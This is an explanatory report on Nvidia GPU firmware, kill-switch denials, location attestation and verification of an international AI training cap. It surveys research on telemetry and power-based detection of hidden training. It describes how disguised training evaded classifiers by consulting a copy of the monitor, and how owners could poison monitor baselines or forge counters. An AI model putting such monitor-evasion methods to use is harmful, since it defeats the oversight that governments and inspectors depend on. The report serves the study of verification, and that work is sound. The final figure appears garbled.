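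Both sides had other interests in the dispute, since Nvidia wanted to keep selling to China and China's government wanted its companies to depend less on American chips. Beijing kept objecting after the Act changed, and in July 2026 it condemned the plan to add the chip measures to the defence bill, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Each American proposal gives Chinese buyers another reason to doubt Nvidia's denial, even if the chips have not changed.

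There is no public evidence that the denial is false. An ordinary data-centre GPU has no internet connection of its own, so a command to switch it off would have to reach it through the host or other equipment in the data centre. An owner could block the command by disconnecting that equipment from outside networks.

Outsiders can't fully confirm the denial either. Researchers can study GSP-RM's machine code, but a trigger that stopped the GPU on a certain date, or after an unusual message, could be a very small part of it. Once an owner had installed the firmware, such a trigger would need nothing more from them, and disconnecting the data centre wouldn't stop one that depended only on a date. Nvidia could make its denial easier to check by letting independent experts inspect the source code and confirm that it produces the firmware Nvidia ships.

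Nvidia's distinction applies less clearly to Fleet Intelligence than it did in 2025. Fleet Intelligence still can't change or stop a GPU, and its users know it is running. But neoclouds outside the United States now have to accept it to do business with Nvidia, so their consent is no longer as free as the word "optional" implied.

### A remote command and a signed update

Nvidia's denial is about what its chips can do now, but the company could still sign a version of GSP-RM that won't start the GPU without permission. That version would work as an off switch on any Blackwell GPU where it was installed.

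The table separates this power from a remote command and from something Nvidia can already do, which is to revoke a GPU's certificate.

| Power | Does Nvidia have it? | What it needs from the owner | Effect on the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A remote off command | Nvidia denies it | A connection that carries the command to the GPU | It stops |
| Signed firmware that halts the GPU | Nvidia could write and sign it | Installing the firmware and not going back | It stops |
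| Revoking the GPU's certificate | Yes | Nothing | It keeps computing but fails attestation |

An owner could refuse the new firmware by keeping a working older version. An owner who updated by mistake could go back to that version unless rollback protection covered GSP-RM. After a public announcement, all owners would know not to update.

Nvidia could pressure owners to install the halting code by putting it in the same release as an important security fix, or by withholding support from customers with older versions. If the first firmware for a new generation of GPUs included the limit, owners would only have to buy the chip for the limit to apply.

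Owners would readily install a harmful update if they didn't know what it contained, and Nvidia's signature would make it look trustworthy. But if Nvidia did this once, every later customer would have a reason to delay updates, including ones that fix security holes. This loss of trust would hurt Nvidia whether it acted for its own reasons or under a government order.

This makes the Chinese regulator's concern reasonable even if Nvidia's statement is true. A buyer of Nvidia's chips depends on the company's future conduct and on the laws of the country where it is based. The same is true of most complex products that receive signed updates. Chinese customers can reduce the risk by testing each update on a few isolated machines before installing it widely, but they can't write a replacement for GSP-RM that the GPU will accept.

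### The Clipper chip

Nvidia's main historical example against kill switches is the Clipper chip, which the American government introduced in 1993. The National Security Agency designed the chip to encrypt telephone calls, but government agencies kept a copy of each chip's key so that police with legal authority could listen. Nvidia points out that researchers found fundamental flaws in the system, that it created a central weakness for adversaries to attack, and that it damaged users' confidence. Few people bought the chip, and the government gave up on it.

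The Clipper chip's best-known flaw weakens part of Nvidia's comparison. Before each call, the chip sent a block of data that would let investigators recover the encryption key. The receiving chip tested the block with a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the data to catch errors. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed, which didn't take long because there were only 65,536 possible checksums. The user could then make a strongly encrypted call without sending a block that investigators could use to recover the key.

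Blaze's attack let users escape the government's control but did not let criminals listen to anyone's calls. It is therefore better evidence that owners can defeat a built-in control than that outsiders will take it over. Designers of licences and location checks have to worry about this kind of failure, in which every part of the system seems to be working while the owner bypasses it.

The Clipper argument is weak against location reporting. The Clipper system stored keys that could decrypt private conversations, whereas a location check needs no such keys, because the GPU signs a random number and reveals nothing about its customers' data. An openly declared requirement is also not the "secret backdoor" that Nvidia's post condemns. Nvidia's adoption of Fleet Intelligence suggests that the company, too, sees a difference between location reporting and Clipper.

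The argument against a kill switch is much stronger. Nvidia notes that hospitals use its GPUs in scanners and air-traffic systems use them to process radar. One stolen key or mistaken command could stop many machines at once. Lawmakers have partly addressed this by limiting the June text to data-centre chips. Designers can also require several organisations to approve a command, or use licences that run out gradually so that owners have time to react. These measures would make a sudden mass shutdown less likely, but somebody could still cause a slow one.

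Nvidia's warning about single points of failure also applies to its own signing key, since anyone who stole the key could sign firmware that halts GPUs or spies on their users. Owners would still have to install the firmware, but they routinely install what Nvidia signs. A kill switch would add a faster way to misuse control over GPUs and a second set of keys to protect.

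## Could this machinery verify a treaty on AI

Location reports help one government enforce its own export rules. A treaty would be harder to verify, because each state would have to convince a rival that suspects it of cheating. Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the threshold for an American reporting rule until January 2025. Each must then show the other that its large stock of Nvidia GPUs complies.

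To see how much hardware a violation would take, assume that an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. Reaching the cap would take:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ GPU-seconds, or about 2.9 million GPU-days

A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days, and a cluster of 100,000 would need about 29 days. Inspectors could therefore ignore small users, but they would have to notice if 10,000 GPUs went missing, which is only 0.25% of the roughly 4 million Hoppers Nvidia had sold by October 2025.

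### What each state has to prove

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that the computing a state declares obeys the rules and checking that the state has declared all of it. For the training cap, each state would have to prove five claims.

| Claim | What signed firmware and attestation could contribute | What inspectors would still lack |
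|---|---|---|
| These are all our AI chips | Proof of each declared GPU's identity | Any sign of undeclared chips |
| They are where we say they are | Signed replies to timed location checks | Replies from hidden GPUs |
| We ran the training we declared | A signed log of each GPU's work | A GPU that keeps such a log today |
| Each run stayed under the cap | A count of operations on each GPU | A way to tell which operations went into which model |
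| Our declared chips did nothing else | A meter that reveals unexplained working hours | A meter the owner can't alter |

Baker and colleagues judge a verification system by its weakest part, because a state that wants to cheat will fake whichever claim is easiest. Perfect attestation on declared GPUs would achieve little if the state could hide 10,000 others.

### Finding undeclared chips

A hidden GPU sends no attestation reports, and inspectors who don't know it exists won't notice that the reports are missing. To find it, they would have to start from production records. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Device identity would help, because an owner couldn't present the same GPU in two data centres by changing its label.

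Ansari thinks a register of new chips is achievable soon, partly because fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. The millions of GPUs already sold are a bigger problem, because neither government has a complete list of those in China.

Even without firmware checks, large clusters are hard to hide. Ten thousand of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, at up to 1,200 watts each, could draw 12 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the heat, and employees can disclose that a cluster exists. Ansari points out that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, so inspectors could use these signs to decide where to look but not to establish what a cluster was being used for.

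Licences that expire would eventually make hidden GPUs useless, but neither state is likely to give its rival the power to refuse renewals. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version in which a small, known group of the owner's own chips approves the licences. The rival monitors all communication with those chips, so it can see every approval but can't block any. This scheme would still depend on GPUs that enforce licences reliably, and the AI chips designed by China's Huawei don't run Nvidia's firmware.

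### What firmware could learn about a training run

GSP-RM manages the GPU's resources, so it could probably record when a program started and how much of the GPU the program used. Performance counters could add totals for arithmetic, memory traffic and data sent over the links between GPUs.

These totals don't show whether a GPU was training a model or running a finished one, because both consist mostly of matrix multiplication. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found matrix multiplication accounts for more than 90% of the arithmetic in large language models. At the speed assumed above, a count of 10²⁰ operations means that an H100 worked for about three days, either on training or on answering customers' questions.

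*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that developers have trained large models at low numerical precision, which means the GPU uses fewer digits in each calculation. Inspectors therefore couldn't rely on precision to identify training. Watching whether a model's weights, the numbers it learns, keep changing in memory is more promising. *Mechanisms to Verify* rates the feasibility of this method within three years as medium.

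Patterns over time are more informative than totals. For each piece of text, training runs the model forwards, as ordinary use does, and then runs a backward pass to work out how to change the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training needs about three times as much energy as ordinary use for the same text.

Rahman and Tajdari used such patterns in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) to build a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases. They took nine standard readings, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second from nine models of Nvidia GPU. Across 1,404 runs, the classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.

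Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier. In one disguise, the program ran its own copy of the classifier and trained only while the copy's estimate of the chance of training was below 30%. When the estimate rose, the program switched to other work. Disguises designed using access to the classifier escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After the classifier was retrained on some of them, it caught between 43% and 87% of the ones it had not yet seen.

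Those results are less alarming for a cap on large training runs, because the disguises that worked hid training on single GPUs. When Rahman and Tajdari spread disguised training over several GPUs, the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it. But they used at most eight GPUs at once, and a run that broke the cap would need thousands.

The classifier also mistook about 3% of other work for training. In a data centre where 100,000 GPUs were doing permitted work, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 at a time. Inspectors would have to look for large groups of GPUs that the classifier kept flagging together for weeks.

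All of this assumes that the readings are true. Monfared and colleagues warn that someone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that the H100 has no sealed log. Rahman and Tajdari therefore want the monitoring program to be attested and the readings to come through verified firmware, with a signature from the GPU and a fresh random number each time. Signed firmware could provide that protection, but Nvidia would have to write it.

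### Counting operations across many chips

Even an accurate counter counts only one chip's operations, whereas the treaty caps the operations that go into one model. Adding the totals that chips pass to each other would count some work twice. Petrie and Aarne give an example in which chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. Chip B performs another 1,000 and sends the result back with a total of 3,000. If chip A adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000.

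The proposed solution is for each chip to keep a list with an entry for every chip whose work could have influenced its data. Chip A's list would contain 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for chip B. When the chips exchange data, they also exchange lists, and each keeps the higher number for any chip that appears on both. A list covering a million sources would take up only about 30 megabytes.

A developer could still split a large run into several smaller ones by saving a half-trained model and loading it later as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor inspect incoming data, or that the chips block large amounts of data until three months after somebody registers its hash. With that delay, reaching 10²⁷ operations through ten runs of 10²⁶ would take at least 30 months.

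The lists work only if something checks all the data that enters and leaves each GPU. GSP-RM doesn't do this, which is one reason Petrie and colleagues propose new hardware. In their design, an extra processor beside the AI chip checks the data.

### Measurements that don't rely on Nvidia's firmware

Inspectors could avoid relying on the GPU's own readings by attaching sensors to its power supply. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current 10 million times a second. They distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy on models their classifier had not seen, about as well as Rahman and Tajdari did with internal readings.

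*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that flags any current that looks different from recordings of one H200 doing permitted work, so it needs no examples of training. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

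The method depends on clean recordings of the permitted work, and the GPU's owner could spoil them. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training. It raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so inspectors would have had no sign that anything was wrong. The test also used a single GPU and a very small model.

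Monfared and colleagues instead send the GPU a new puzzle and time its answer. A GPU that is busy with undeclared work should answer late. This method needs no trusted firmware, but a late answer shows only that the GPU was busy. They present their measurements as indicators rather than proof.

### Why a passing report might not convince a rival

Suppose that Nvidia writes firmware that counts operations honestly, and an American data centre sends Chinese inspectors a report showing that all its GPUs run that firmware. The inspectors would have to accept four further premises before the report told them anything:

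1. Nvidia has not signed a secret version that permits hidden training. Baker and colleagues warn that firmware in effect attests to itself, so a malicious version might report that it was the approved one.

2. Nvidia has certified only keys that are inside real GPUs. The company could also certify a key on an ordinary computer, which could then sign reports for a GPU that didn't exist.

3. The approved firmware does what Nvidia says it does, although its source code is closed.

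4. The chip matches its published description, including the boot ROM that starts the chain of checks.

All four depend on Nvidia, which is subject to American law. There is no evidence that Nvidia has done any of these things, but the inspectors would have to consider whether the American government could secretly order it to.

This machinery would give the United States better evidence about China than it would give China about the United States. China can't sign Nvidia's firmware or certify false GPUs, so a report from a Chinese data centre would be hard to forge without a physical attack or an exploitable bug. China would also still have to trust American-signed updates on its own GPUs. This imbalance makes the machinery a poor basis for a treaty between equals.

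### Sharing control of the firmware

One remedy is to require several signatures on each update. In Petrie and Aarne's version, the chip hashes the new firmware and checks each signature against a list of approved signers. It ignores duplicates and signatures from anyone not on the list, and installs the update once it has counted enough valid signatures. If the chip required both an American and a Chinese signature, neither state could change the firmware alone.

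Either state could also block an urgent security fix. Giving keys to three neutral states and requiring any three of the five signatures would prevent that, but the neutral states could then approve an update that both rivals opposed.

A more basic problem is that current GPUs require only Nvidia's signature on firmware, so the company could sign another release that leaves this rule out. Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the manufacturer's key and giving its authority to the verifier. Nvidia's Ampere cards with a separate security chip support key revocation, but a treaty would also need a way to install the new signers' keys.

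Publishing the source code would address the doubt about what the firmware does. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. Chinese engineers could compile the code, hash the result and compare that hash with the one in an American GPU's report. They could still miss a backdoor in the code, and a match wouldn't rule out a secret version of the firmware that gave a false report.

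GSP-RM contains about 9 MB of machine code, so reading all of it would be a huge job. Baker and colleagues note that people have found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in Linux in recent years, even after decades of public scrutiny, and have more confidence in programs of tens of thousands of lines. The code that counts operations for a treaty should therefore be small and separate from GSP-RM, although this would require Nvidia to redesign part of its firmware.

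Open-source security chips would go further by letting both states inspect the design of the processor that does the checking. Ansari mentions two existing designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three such processors from different manufacturers and accepting the answer that at least two of them give. Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors would have to confirm that the open-source part actually controls the chip and isn't a decoy beside the real one.

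Checking that a chip matches its design requires physical inspection. Engineers can strip the chip layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the design. This destroys the chip. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. To save time, inspectors could strip 100 copies, each down to a different layer. At $30,000 per GPU, that would cost $3 million in hardware alone. Examining only the security processor would be much cheaper, but Nvidia would have to disclose that part of its design.

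Inspection is the most important remedy because the other three all assume that the hardware does what Nvidia claims. Inspections would have to continue throughout the treaty, because Nvidia could show inspectors a compliant chip one year and ship a different one the next.

### Three assessments of existing chip security

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and concluded that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to withstand a determined state. They point to the industry's mixed record. In 2020, for example, a graduate student used a laptop to break one of Intel's certified security modules. Nvidia also had no bug bounty program to pay outsiders for reporting flaws. A hardware flaw could be impossible to repair, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

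Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have a processor used only for security, the Foundation Security Processor. Critics who say Nvidia's GPUs lack one cite the GSP, which has many other jobs, and overlook this processor. But the Foundation Security Processor mainly checks firmware at start-up, and a treaty would need monitoring that continued afterwards.

Baker and colleagues still value on-chip checks because they give the most direct view of a GPU's work. They propose these checks as one of six layers of verification, each able to expose cheating without the others. Two more layers would use devices outside the chip, one sampling network traffic and the other measuring physical signals such as power use. The remaining three would rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

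Petrie and colleagues would rely less on Nvidia's own security by adding an extra processor and a tamper-proof enclosure. They are confident that some version of this design is feasible, but accept that early versions may have to compromise on security. In the technical volume, Petrie and Aarne treat firmware changes as a faster option that is limited by whatever protection the chip already has.

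Ansari rates 20 mechanisms from "currently deployable" to "speculative" and asks which a treaty would need. Physical inspection is ready, but on-chip metering, proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware off-switches all need more research. Ansari finds that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. Systems for checking cloud companies' customers are much closer to use, but they do little to verify what a rival state does in its own data centres.

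Ansari cites CNAS's estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, followed by 4 years before enough chips have them. Counting from April 2026, when Ansari's taxonomy appeared, enough chips would have them between late 2031 and early 2034. Ansari thinks today's few producers could lose control over chip manufacturing by about 2032 in a pessimistic case, or 2036 in an optimistic one. A slow start could therefore mean the technology is ready only after governments have lost the power to require it.

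These dates are rough, and the feasibility ratings are Ansari's own reading of the literature. One rating has already become less certain. Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested whether classifiers could recognise disguised training, but Rahman and Tajdari published such a test two months later.

All three assessments conclude that today's chips are not secure enough for a treaty, but they aren't independent. Ansari draws heavily on Petrie's designs and on RAND's work, and Kulp contributed to both RAND's licensing proposal and the six-layer study. None of the assessments involved using a state laboratory's resources to attack a GPU, so the money and effort needed to defeat Nvidia's protections remain unknown.

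### Evidence of tampering or resistance to it

A state could use an ion beam to rewire a chip's circuits or place tiny probes on it to read its secrets. Ansari argues that a treaty doesn't need chips that withstand these attacks, because the attacks are slow and a violation would need thousands of altered GPUs. Inspectors would only have to be able to tell that someone had tampered with the chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material in a similar way. Its seals, cameras and visits make it likely that somebody will notice if a country diverts uranium, though they don't physically prevent it.

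Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals were apparently breakable, but they doubt that anyone could tamper with a large share of a data centre's chips unnoticed. A simple sampling calculation supports them. Suppose a state alters 10,000 of its 100,000 declared GPUs, and inspectors examine 30 at random. The chance that they miss every altered GPU is about 0.9³⁰, or 4%. This assumes that they recognise tampering when they see it and that the owner can't influence the sample.

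If a state altered every chip at the factory, sampling wouldn't catch it, because inspectors would have no unaltered chip for comparison. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from governments. Inspectors would need the chip's design and an electron microscope to find the change, and a seal on the server wouldn't help.

The opposing view is that evidence may come too late. A state with 100,000 linked H100s could expel the inspectors and reach the cap in 29 days. The violation would be obvious, but the state would have the model and could copy it to other computers. Petrie and Aarne therefore say that a promise about future use needs an enclosure that permanently disables the chip if someone breaks in, for example by sending a destructive voltage through it.

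With such an enclosure, each state would have reason to fear false alarms, and perhaps that its rival could trigger them. Petrie and Aarne can't estimate the cost per chip, but they think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today. A treaty signed soon would therefore have to rely on evidence of tampering.

The evidence must give the other state enough warning to respond. If a violation takes 290 days, monthly inspections leave that state time to protest, impose sanctions or restart its own training. If it takes 29 days, monthly inspections could miss it, and the treaty would need continuous monitoring. Negotiators could slow a violation by limiting how many GPUs each state may link together. That limit would become less useful as developers got better at training models across distant data centres. According to Ansari, start-ups had already trained models of up to 10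 billion parameters this way.
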